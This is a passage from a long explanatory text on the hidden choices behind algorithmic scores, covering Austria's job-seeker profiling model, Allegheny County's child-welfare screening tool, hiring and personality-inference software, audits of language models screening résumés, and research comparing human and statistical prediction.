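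The most controversial number was the −0.14 weight for "female" in an illustrative model that Synthesis published. In a logistic regression like this one, that weight lowers a woman's score by about three points in the middle of the scale. A man with a score of 68% would be in group A, while a woman with otherwise identical records would score 65% and be in group B, where she would get more support. The published weights were for the seven-month target, though, and group C depends on the two-year target. A similar penalty there would lower a woman's score from 26% to about 23% and put her in group C, which loses AMS programmes.

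The AMS answered its critics by saying that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. *An algorithm for the unemployed?*, an Austrian Academy of Sciences project page about the research, quotes AMS board member Johannes Kopf as saying that the system takes this reality into account but "logically it cannot discriminate itself". The AMS also defended the model by claiming the "highest objectivity possible", by which it meant accuracy as well as equal treatment.

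But the agency partly constructed that reality when it chose what to predict. A person who often takes short contracts might have a good chance of 90 days' work in seven months, while a person recovering from an illness might have a better chance over two years. Which of them has the better prospects depends on the target. And even if women do find work less often, the AMS still has to decide whether to respond with more training or less.

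### How one measure hid the errors

To show that the model worked, Synthesis reported its precision, the share of people placed in a group who turned out to belong there. Precision was 80% to 84% for group A and 81% to 91% for group C, in nine selected populations. Synthesis gave no figures for group B, or for people with a migration background at the start of their unemployment.

Allhutter and colleagues show how little we can learn from precision alone. In their example, 30% of job seekers belong in group A, and two models each have a precision of 80%, but one is 88% accurate and the other 76%. For 100 job seekers, these percentages give the following counts.

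| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in group A | 30 | 10 |
| Rightly placed there | 24 | 8 |
| Wrongly placed there | 6 | 2 |
| Belong in group A but left out | 6 | 22 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 76% |

The second model misses 22 of the 30 people who would soon have found work. They would go into group B and take training places they didn't need, so most of the model's errors would cost the agency money. The first model is more accurate overall, but it wrongly puts three times as many people in the group with less support. Someone who knew only that precision was 80% couldn't tell which situation Austria was in.

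The Ombudsman Board still mentioned that precision ranged from 80% to 85% when it addressed doubts about the missing soft skills. An OECD report comparing countries' systems gave an "accuracy" for Austria that, according to Allhutter and colleagues, may have been precision.

The Ombudsman Board also observed that if the predictions for people with poor prospects were nearly always right, then the AMS's support had not improved those people's prospects. Improving them is an employment service's job, so high accuracy in group C partly reflects the AMS's failure to help.

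### A test on young people in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues were the first to test the published model on real job seekers. They used a survey of people who registered as unemployed in Vienna between April and September 2014, linked to official records of their work and education. From this they took 678 people under 25, for whom the AMS had a separate version of the model, and matched 15 of its features as closely as they could. They had to guess at some definitions, such as care obligations, for which they counted women with at least one child.

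They then applied the AMS's weights without retraining, used its 66% cut-off, and checked who had worked at least 90 days within seven months. The results come from about 200 people, the 30% they set aside as test data.

The model was right about 67% of the people in the test group. Its reported error rates imply that only about a third of them found enough work, so a program that put everybody in group B would have been right about as often. Of the people the model placed in group A, 50% found enough work, compared with 73% in the AMS's documentation. The error rates also imply that this 50% is based on only about 20 people, too few for a precise estimate, although the researchers obtained similar results from all 678.

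Their own logistic regression did only slightly better, at 69%. The AMS's weights may therefore matter less than how hard it is to predict young people's work from a few administrative facts.

The model overestimated women's chances of finding work relative to men's, which the argument over −0.14 would not suggest. Women in the test group found work nine percentage points more often than men, but the model placed them in group A 19 points more often. The ratio the researchers report implies that it placed about 21% of women and under 2% of men there. Among people who did not find enough work, women were 19 points more likely than men to be wrongly placed in group A. Group A gets less support, so these women would have missed help they needed because of their high scores.

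The harm might have been smaller in practice. The AMS told the Ombud for Equal Treatment that people under 25 would keep full support whatever their group. Some people in the data had also received help from the AMS, which could have changed their outcomes. We can learn little from the test about older job seekers, because their models had different weights.

Achterhold and colleagues also tried standard methods for reducing bias. One of them changes some of the predictions for each sex until the error rates are about equal. It cut the average gap in those rates from 19 points to one and lowered accuracy from 67% to 64%. But only 38% of the people the method placed in group A found enough work, so more of those who lost support would have needed it.

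### What Allegheny County predicts

When a teacher or neighbour calls Allegheny County's hotline about a child, staff called screeners take the report. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse or severe neglect. For other reports, such as those about truancy, less severe neglect or a parent's drug use, screeners decide with a supervisor whether to investigate. Between 2010 and 2016, they closed 52% of these reports without investigating. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives screeners a score from 1 to 20 for such reports.

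Hotline screeners in Allegheny County want to know whether a child is in danger, but the county has no reliable record of that. Its Department of Human Services explains the problem in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a package of eight documents by the department, the tool's developers and its evaluators. Deaths and near-deaths are too rare for a model to learn from. Only 21 children in the records had died or nearly died more than 50 days after a report. Most reports never lead to a meaningful official finding of maltreatment. The developers therefore had the model predict foster placement within two years, which the county does record, and trained it on children whose cases staff had investigated.

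At first the score had a second target, whether someone would report the child again after staff had closed a report. The county dropped this target in 2018. Repeated calls could come from parents fighting over custody, and racial imbalance was greater in hotline reports than at any other stage.

The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". The score actually estimates whether child-protection workers and judges will place a child in foster care. Many children come to harm without entering foster care, and a child can enter it because officials judged the home unsafe, rightly or wrongly. The county argues that placement is reasonably independent of its staff because a judge decides and everyone involved has a lawyer. But the judge only considers families whom the county has brought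 to court.

The developers recognised the problem and looked for evidence outside the system by linking the scores to records from a children's hospital. For the first version of the tool, 3.14% of children with the highest score had a hospital visit for a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those with the lowest. For the second version, children labelled high-risk had 46% higher odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury, but the increase was smaller for Black children (23%) than for others (60%). As a check, the developers also tested for a link with cancer, which neglect doesn't cause, and found no clear link overall. This is good evidence that the score is related to harm, but it doesn't show that the score measures harm, especially for Black children, for whom the link is weaker.

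### The features and the test

The developers of the first version began with more than 800 variables from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, mental health, public benefits and other records. They dropped any with a t-ratio below 1.6. The t-ratio compares the size of a variable's weight with the uncertainty about that weight. They then refitted the model on 50 random samples and kept variables with a t-ratio above 2.2, which left 112. Footnotes describe both cut-offs as "rather arbitrary" and the result of trial and error.

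The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit research group, began their audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, with these footnotes. They argue that a cut-off like this could decide whether a parent's mental-health diagnosis or history of claiming benefits makes an investigation more likely. Most cut-offs of this kind are arbitrary, but developers rarely admit it, as these did in their footnotes.

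The main test of the tool was its AUC, the measure of ranking that Bach and colleagues used to tune their models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the first report, the tool's AUC was about 0.77. The developers later realised that some children in the training data had siblings in the test data, which made the test too easy, and they corrected the figure to 0.70.

For the second version, the developers compared four methods. Plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.64. The other three, including LASSO, which drops features that add little, had AUCs of about 0.76. These three would have flagged different families, another case of model multiplicity. The county chose LASSO because its simple list of weights is easier to check and its accuracy was similar for Black children and other children.

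### From a child's chance to a family's label

The model estimates each child's probability of entering foster care, and the tool converts it into one of 20 scores. Each score covers 5% of the records from 2010 to 2014, so a score of 20 means that the child's estimated probability is as high as in the top 5% of those records. About half of those top cases ended in foster care within two years, so a score of 20 does not mean that removal is nearly certain.

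Screeners see only the highest score in the household, or a label based on it, rather than a score for each child. A family might have three children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. If the report is about the youngest, whose score is low, the whole family still gets the "high-risk" label because one child scores at least 18 and at least one is under 16. An investigation then becomes the default, and a supervisor who wants to close the report has to justify it in writing.

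The county looks at everyone because staff must assess every child in the home, and which of them the record names as the victim is often arbitrary. But a household needs only one high score to be labeled high-risk, so large families have more chances of getting the label. Scores of 18 or above cover 15% of the children's records, yet about 24% of reports met the high-risk rule.

The ACLU audit found that this choice widened the racial gap. When each child had a separate score, similar shares of Black children and other children fell at most points on the scale, except at 1 and 20. Under the household rule, 33% of households with at least one Black member received the high-risk label, compared with 20% of other households. Household size did not explain the gap, because Black households also had higher scores than other households of the same size.

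The developers had reported their test results for individual children, although the county uses the tool on households. When the auditors measured performance by household, the results were sometimes worse and the racial differences larger.

The auditors also retrained the model without certain features. Records of juvenile probation appeared in 27% of reports on Black households and 9% of reports on others. Leaving them out lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, and over 10% fewer of the affected families would have been labeled high-risk. A builder who wanted only the highest AUC would keep these records, but a county could reasonably give up 0.002 of AUC to label fewer families high-risk.

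Another group of features records whether a person has *ever* been in a database such as the county jail's. A parent who spent a night in jail on a charge that the prosecutor later dropped stays marked for life. The jail feature applied to 65% of reports on Black households and 40% of reports on others. Leaving out all the "ever-in" features also gave an AUC of 0.737. In reports that named five or more people, leaving them out narrowed the racial gap in high-risk labels only from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

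The mental-health data had a different flaw. It came from public services, so therapy that a parent paid for privately did not appear in it. The auditors compared people who matched on every other feature the model used, and those associated with an alleged perpetrator who had used public mental-health services scored up to three points higher.

The developers had already made one such choice. They tested the first version with and without race as a feature. Including race raised the Black share of the group automatically recommended for investigation from 51% to 56%. Both versions caught 49% of the cases in which a child had died or nearly died, so the developers recommended leaving race out, and the county did.

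### The county's reply

The county did not comment on the audit when the auditors wrote to it twice in early 2023, but it has its own evidence in favour of the tool. The first piece of evidence is an ethics review that it commissioned from two academics, Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley. On its web page, the county calls the review "independent" and says it found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because the tool was more accurate than earlier practice. But the 2019 package lists both reviewers as members of the consortium that won the contract to build the tool. That connection makes it hard to call their review independent, though their arguments may still be right.

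The evaluations are stronger evidence. Stanford University researchers won a separate contract to study the tool's effects. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes their comparison of about 31,000 children reported in the 18 months before the tool with about 34,000 reported after it. Staff investigated about the same proportion of reports as they would have without the tool, but the children they investigated were more likely to need services afterwards, according to investigators who never saw the scores. The gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case also narrowed, mainly because it opened more cases for white children.

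Other results were disappointing. When staff closed a first report about a child, people were just as likely as before to report the child again. Screeners did not become more consistent, although the analysis included only 11 of them and could have detected only a large change. The county changed its rules on home visits at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the tool's effect. It had decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons.

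A second Stanford evaluation, which the county summarised in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), had a better comparison because it also followed reports of abuse, which staff must investigate and for which they don't use the tool. The racial gap in opened cases shrank by 92% for the scored reports and by 15% for the abuse reports. The gap in investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared, but only the result for opened cases was statistically significant. Most of the later period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

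The same summary covers two studies by other researchers. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a different method on Allegheny's data and estimated that the tool removed 46% of the gap in investigations and 73% of the gap in removals. Mills and colleagues tested a similar tool in a Colorado county through a randomised trial, which Allegheny had declined to run, and found that the tool halved the gap in investigations. In *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, a digest of this research, the county reports that the gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8.

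These results are compatible with the audit's. The auditors counted how often the tool labels Black households and other households high risk. The evaluators compared the county's decisions with those it made before it had any structured risk assessment. A tool can give more Black families a high-risk label and still narrow the gap in investigations, if the gap was wider when screeners relied on judgement alone. Someone deciding whether to keep the tool needs the evaluators' comparison. The audit is more useful for deciding whether to keep the household rule or the probation records, because the evaluations tested the tool only as a whole.

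### What the screeners did with the scores

The evaluations also tested the tool among staff who often ignored it. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff investigated only 61% of the reports that the first version had marked for automatic investigation, but they also investigated 31% of the reports with low scores. In a survey in early 2017, half of the screeners said they were confident that the tool could assess risk, and 11% said they always used it.

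According to the ACLU audit, a study by Cheng and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigations was smaller than it would have been if screeners had always followed the tool. Some screeners disregarded a high score when they thought a family's poverty was the main reason for it. They had to guess at the reason because the screen did not show them the values of the features.

The county presents screeners' freedom to override the score as a safeguard. The AMS similarly expected caseworkers to correct for motivation and other things missing from the data, and Synthesis called the score a "second opinion". But the AMS also expected the system to save time, and explaining a disagreement to a job seeker takes longer than accepting the group on the screen. Allhutter and colleagues point to Poland, where counsellors hardly ever changed the group that a similar system had assigned. Allegheny's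 screeners show that staff can resist a score, but staff elsewhere may not.

### What was public, and what was policy

| | Austria | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| Published by the agency or its contractor | Weights of an illustrative model, and precision for selected populations | Methods, full lists of features, evaluations, and the corrected AUC |
| Obtained by asking | The sources of the data, the four populations, and a second reason for the cut-offs | The weights, anonymised training records, and three months of live data |
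| Unexplained when researchers wrote | Why the targets ran for seven months and two years, and who counts as having a migration background | Why the county kept features that barely improved the AUC |

Allegheny was much more open than Austria, which made criticism possible. The auditors could retrain the model because the county gave them the records. In Austria, information about the system came out in parts, through a parliamentary question, two official bodies and the digital-rights group Epicenter Works. Synthesis wrote its second report, on the system's social effects, only after the criticism began.

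Some of the choices in both systems were technical, such as preferring an AUC of 0.76 to one of 0.64. Others looked technical, but no test result could have settled them. The AMS's 25% cut-off determines who loses access to training, and the household rule determines whether a family faces an investigation because of a child nobody called about. Both agencies' documents describe these choices mostly as design details.

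Austria's data protection authority stopped the AMS system in 2020, and the dispute reached the Supreme Administrative Court. Allegheny County had moved to a third version of its tool by the time of the audit, but the auditors believed that several of the same decisions still shaped it. In October 2026 the county's web page described the tool as in use.

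## What choices lie behind hiring scores?

Austria's employment service and Allegheny County had to explain their scores to officials, auditors and the press, but private employers rarely have to explain theirs. They usually buy scores from a vendor, which keeps the weights and training records to itself. If the nurse gave up on coaching and applied straight to a hospital, software might rank her résumé, score how she plays a puzzle game, analyse a video of her answers or infer her personality from her LinkedIn page. She probably wouldn't know. Rhea, Markey and colleagues write in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) that employers typically don't tell job seekers when software screens them. They also cite the head of ZipRecruiter, an online job marketplace, who estimated that software reads at least three-quarters of all résumés.

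### Who counted as a good employee?

A hiring tool that learns from data needs some record of success. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sales job, where the software might look for people likely to bring in the most revenue. Zuiderveen Borgesius also considers punctuality as a measure of success, which could hurt people with an immigrant background. If they are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and late buses will delay them more often, and the software will give them lower scores even if they are better at the job.

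| Kind of tool | What the software reads | Usual target | Who supplied the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé ranking | Résumés | Whom the employer hired or shortlisted before, or closeness to a job description | Earlier recruiters, or whoever wrote the description |
| Game or video assessment | Moves in a game, or speech and facial expressions | Reviews, sales or length of stay of current staff | Managers and company records |
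| Personality inference | Résumés, online profiles or video | Traits such as conscientiousness | The people assessed, or observers who rated them |
| Language-model screening | Résumés and a written instruction | None specific to the job | Nobody at the employer |

A tool trained on past hiring decisions learns which candidates earlier recruiters preferred. Amazon abandoned such a tool in 2018 because it had picked up signs of gender in CVs and marked women down.

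For assessments based on games or videos, the employer's own staff often supply the training examples. The hospital might ask its 60 nurses to play the games, then train a model to link their play to their managers' reviews. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) points out weaknesses in this approach. Some of the nurses won't take part, and managers' reviews can be biased against minorities. The hospital also doesn't know how the people it turned down would have done. If it has always rejected applicants with long employment gaps, the model can't learn that some of them would have been excellent.

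Hiring software that scores personality has to infer a trait from video or text, then infer fit for the job from that trait. Both inferences depend on records that somebody made. Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* describes a study in which the psychologist Louis Hickman and colleagues collected four samples of mock video interviews. They could train software to predict either each person's own answers to a personality questionnaire or interviewers' ratings of that person. Software trained on the interviewers' ratings showed some validity, while software trained on the questionnaires showed little, although both were meant to measure the same five traits.

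An employer who uses a general-purpose language model to screen résumés may not choose a target. The model's developer trained it to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of, without data on, for example, which nurses did well at the hospital that is hiring. How it scores candidates depends on that training and on whatever the employer writes in the prompt.

Raghavan and colleagues don't think vendors have an obviously better option, because nobody can define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect data on it. The hospital still has to pick a measure, and the nurse has no way to find out which one it picked.

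### What vendors tell the public

In April 2019 Raghavan and colleagues tried to find out how vendors make these choices. They started with 322 recruitment companies, narrowed the list to 18 that used predictive software to assess applicants, and read everything on those companies' websites, including reports and webinars. Eleven vendors offered questionnaires, six analysed video interviews and six used games. Some offered more than one type of assessment.

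Of the 18 vendors, 15 adapted their assessments to the client, and eight built them from data on the client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client decide what to predict.

Only five vendors in the study published anything about validation, the evidence that scores are related to how people perform, and two of those only stated that validation had taken place. Good&Co published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questions, but nothing similar for the algorithm that recommended candidates for "culture fit". Many more vendors, 15 in all, mentioned bias. The study covers only public statements from 2019, so some vendors may have shown better evidence to their clients, and practices may have changed since.

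The vendors that made concrete promises about fairness relied on the four-fifths rule. Under American guidelines from 1978, an employer may be at legal risk if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 38 of every 100 women, the ratio is 76%, below the 80% threshold. HireVue and pymetrics, two of the best-known vendors, checked their models for such gaps and, when they found one, removed the features most closely correlated with the protected attribute or gave them less weight.

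Anyone with the pass rates can check a vendor's promise that its tool passes different groups at similar rates, and the promise probably helps some applicants. But a lottery would normally pass the same check. US hiring guidelines also require employers to validate a procedure, or show that it works, only if it produces a gap between groups. A vendor that closes the gap therefore removes the legal need for validation, which Raghavan and colleagues conclude then becomes a business decision.

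### Can software be blind to race and gender?

*Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) examines the marketing of three vendors, HireVue, myInterview and the Munich company Retorio. Retorio described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color". It said it compared the average personality scores of different groups in its data and would correct any significant difference.

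Drage and Mackereth's main objection is that builders can't delete race and gender as separate items, because both affect how people speak, what they have done and how observers interpret their faces. Trying to delete them also does nothing to change the workplace the successful candidate will join. They think tools that claim to find a company's ideal candidate help to create that ideal. In a University of Cambridge summary, they add that the best-fitting candidates will probably resemble the people a company already employs.

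They analysed advertising rather than software, so they can't tell us how biased any of these tools is. Removing a protected attribute can do some good, as Höltgen and Oliver found with census data. But contrary to Retorio's claim, it doesn't make the software blind.

Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, tested that claim in 2021. Its *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) explains the design. An actress answered interview questions in different outfits, using the same words and manner each time. Video producers also digitally altered recordings of a varied group of test subjects. This produced several hundred clips that varied only one thing at a time, which the journalists ran through Retorio's software.

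Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that the software rated the actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. The software rated an Asian test subject much more conscientious and much less neurotic with a bookshelf or art in the background than with a plain wall. When the producers darkened a video of a Black woman, it rated her less agreeable and more neurotic. Changes to the sound made little difference, even though the software was supposed to analyse voice and speech too.

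Retorio replied that such factors count "just like in a normal job interview". They probably do count in normal interviews, but Retorio's *Template external applicant*, a letter for employers to send to candidates, compares the software to a colleague "who is not influenced by your gender, skin color or dialect". The same person appeared with and without the bookshelf, so it can't be defended here as weak evidence of a conscientious owner. The experiment doesn't show whether any employer rejected someone because of such a change, which would depend on how the employer used the scores.

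### One person, two personalities

Rhea and colleagues ran a more systematic test of Crystal and Humantic AI, two tools that infer personality from text. Both score people on the four traits of the DiSC questionnaire, whose publisher advises against using it to screen job applicants. Humantic AI also scores the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists use most. An employer can name an ideal candidate, for example by giving Humantic AI a link to a valued employee's LinkedIn profile, and the software then scores applicants by how closely they match.

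The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, bought ordinary subscriptions to both tools and submitted the same people's details in different forms. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of results. A correlation of 1 means both versions put the students in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. For tests used to make decisions about individuals, a standard textbook sets 0.90 as the bare minimum.

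| Change | Tool | Correlations across traits |
|---|---|---|
| PDF résumé instead of plain text | Crystal | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| PDF résumé instead of Word | Humantic AI | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Humantic AI | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | Crystal | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | Humantic AI | as low as 0.09 |

Crystal gave some students a steadiness score of about 30 when they sent plain text and about 60 when they sent a PDF. For others, the scores were reversed.

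Adding a LinkedIn link had such a large effect on Humantic AI's results because the software seemed to ignore the résumé and take its information from LinkedIn. It also stored the connection between the link and the email address submitted with it, so a blank page with the same email address later received the same personality. One student had listed a referee's contact details, and the software linked the referee's email address to the student's profile.

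The researchers scored some versions about four months apart, so updates to Humantic AI could explain part of the difference between their scores. When they scored the same résumés 31 days apart, the correlations were still above 0.95. The students were also a narrow group, and the tests date from 2020 and 2021.

Vendors could say that a personality score is only an estimate and that all estimates vary a little. How much variation matters depends on a simple model that psychologists use, in which a score is the person's true level of the trait plus an error. Suppose two versions of a test are equally good and their errors are independent. The correlation between the versions, called the reliability *r*, is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait. The correlation between the score and the trait itself is √*r*. For Crystal's dominance scores, where *r* was 0.23,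 that is about 0.48. If dominance had a correlation of 0.2 with doing the job well, and the errors had nothing to do with the job, the score's correlation with doing the job well would be

$$0.2 \times \sqrt{0.23} \approx 0.10.$$

An employer using that score would do barely better than chance. The calculation may make the résumé scores look worse than they are, because most of the errors could come from the LinkedIn scores. But both vendors let employers rank people scored from résumés against people scored from LinkedIn, so the nurse's rank could depend on whether she had sent her résumé or her LinkedIn profile.

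A score has to be stable to measure anything, but a stable score can still be worthless, as one based on registration numbers would be. These tools' scores were not stable under several ordinary changes. At the time, Humantic AI claimed 80% to 100% accuracy and Crystal claimed 80%, without further details of how they had measured it.

### Language models as recruiters

Researchers can audit a language model more easily, because anyone can send it thousands of made-up applications. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates for entry-level American jobs. The two candidates in a pair were identical except for their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. The researchers prompted the models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview.

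The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Economists found a similar gap, 1.6 points, when they sent about 83,000 fake applications to large American companies. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear difference. Two of those nine results would no longer be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing 14 models. Most of the newer models also favoured women, and the largest gap was 5.8 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

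These averages hide many decisions that changed with the candidate's name. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points overall, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of all pairs. This implies that it favoured the white name in about 1,460 pairs and the Black name in about 2,180. An employer who looked only at the average gap would miss most of these cases.

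The panel included models up to April 2026, many of them small and cheap, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers turned off reasoning in the GPT-5 models and used one prompt throughout. An employer using a larger model or a more detailed prompt would need to run its own test.

Other audits reach different conclusions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral on 2,484 anonymous résumés. Each résumé had twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. The models had to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

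Every model gave men the higher average salary in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%. With GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. But the male and female versions of the résumés also used different descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers therefore tested four models on 300 résumés, varying the words and the names separately. Male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a man's name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. So part of the gap comes from wording that a real applicant could change.

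Keita and colleagues also review earlier studies. In one from 2025, An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. In another from 2025, Karvonen and Marks added realistic company details to the prompts for models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points, and simple instructions to avoid bias didn't prevent this. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical care, and none of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

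These results show that the direction of a language model's bias can depend on its version, the task and the prompt, so it is hard to say that language models in general are biased for or against any group.

All these audits test whether a model treats equal candidates equally. None tests whether it can identify good employees, so a model that recommends every candidate would show no gap in treatment.

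### Workday and Eightfold in court

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used its screening software and was rejected every time. American discrimination law applies to employers, so the court first had to decide whether it also covered Workday. In 2024 the judge let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its software recommends some candidates and rejects others. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

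Workday denies discriminating. It says its customers make the hiring decisions and its software compares an applicant's qualifications with the job without identifying race, age or disability. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated.

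If the plaintiffs show a large enough gap between groups, the defence will have to show that the screening is job-related. That could reveal the evidence on validity that Raghavan and colleagues couldn't find on vendors' websites. Federal guidance on how discrimination law applies to hiring software disappeared in January 2025, but Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* notes that the law did not change.

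Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California court in January 2026. Eightfold's software gives employers a score for how well each applicant matches a job. The plaintiffs argue that this score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers credit files and background checks, so their case doesn't depend on discrimination. Employers who use such a report must tell the applicant and get permission, and must provide a copy before rejecting anyone because of it. The applicant can then dispute mistakes. The plaintiffs say they got none of this. Eightfold answered that it uses only data that candidates share or its customers provide, and that it does not collect information from social media.

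The dispute is therefore about whether the law treats a match score like a credit report. If it does, the nurse would have a right to see what the hospital's software had recorded about her, whether or not she had been treated worse than anyone else.

### Do structured tests predict performance?

Employers have good reasons to want something better than an informal interview with a manager. Psychologists have compared selection methods for decades by measuring their validity, the correlation between applicants' results and their later performance at work. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), the current standard review by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, ranks structured interviews first, at 0.42. In these interviews, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. Tests of job knowledge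 reach 0.40, samples of the actual work 0.33 and tests of general mental ability 0.31. Unstructured interviews reach only 0.19.

If a hospital hires the higher-scoring half of its applicants, and both scores and performance follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.42 means that about 64% of the people it hires will perform better than the average applicant. With a validity of 0.19, about 56% will, compared with 50% if it picked at random. So structure helps, but even the best single method is often wrong about individuals.

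The review also shows how much such figures depend on researchers' choices. The best-known earlier summary, by Schmidt and Hunter in 1998, gave validities of 0.51 for mental ability and 0.38 for unstructured interviews. Researchers can observe job performance only for people who were hired, so they usually adjust their figures upwards to estimate validity for all applicants. Sackett and colleagues argued that these adjustments had often been too large, and they made smaller adjustments or none.

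This evidence supports giving every candidate the same job-related questions or tasks, but not necessarily using software that infers personality from a video. In the review, general tests of conscientiousness, the most useful Big Five trait, have a validity of 0.19, the same as unstructured interviews. Psychologists have refined these questionnaires for years, and a tool that estimates the trait from a bookshelf or a PDF will probably do worse.

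The most favourable result for AI comes from a system that interviews applicants but doesn't score them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) worked with a recruitment company that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview, together with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The AI-led interviews produced 12% more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise, and more of those applicants were still in the job after a month.

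Most studies of selection tests measure job performance by supervisors' ratings. A well-validated test may therefore repeat supervisors' prejudices, much as the British medical school's program repeated those of its selectors.

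## Are human decisions more open or more accurate?

If the nurse's agency scrapped its score, an adviser would decide who gets coaching. He would need his own idea of who needs help, probably drawn from the job seekers he happens to remember. He would write none of this down, and if the nurse asked why he had passed her over, he might sincerely give her the wrong reason. His predictions would quite possibly also be less accurate than the model's. This is a problem for anyone who objects to the hidden choices in scores, because abolishing a score often means returning the decision to someone like him.

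### Who predicts better?

Psychologists distinguish clinical prediction, in which someone studies a case and judges it in their head, from statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the facts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as age and number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

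Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing a formula's predictions with a person's in a 1954 book, and in every one the formula did at least as well. A later review by Grove covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was more accurate in 64 of them, by a margin comparable to being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The two were roughly even in another 64, and the person was more accurate in eight. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

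People usually had more information than the formulas they were compared with. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades from test scores, school records, personality and interest questionnaires, and an interview with each student. An equation using only an aptitude test and school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. Experience and professional training made little difference to how people compared with formulas.

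This is strong evidence that people are poor at combining facts, but they may still be good at noticing them. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a formula added up 30 ratings taken from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some of them impressionistic. It identified 85% of the patients who did not improve, while the psychiatrists identified 49%. An adviser who hears about the nurse's father learns something useful, but a formula can use it only if her file has a field for it.

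Formulas in general have a better record than some commercial products. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. A formula with two features nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137.

Agencies often say they use both methods. Grove and Meehl reject this as a "plausible-sounding" compromise. Staff can consult both, but when the adviser's decision to coach the nurse conflicts with the formula's result, the agency has to follow one of them.

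All these comparisons measure how well formulas and people predict a recorded outcome, without testing whether that outcome is the right target. The formula predicts it more accurately, but an adviser may be trying to do something else, such as finding the people whom coaching would help most.

### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

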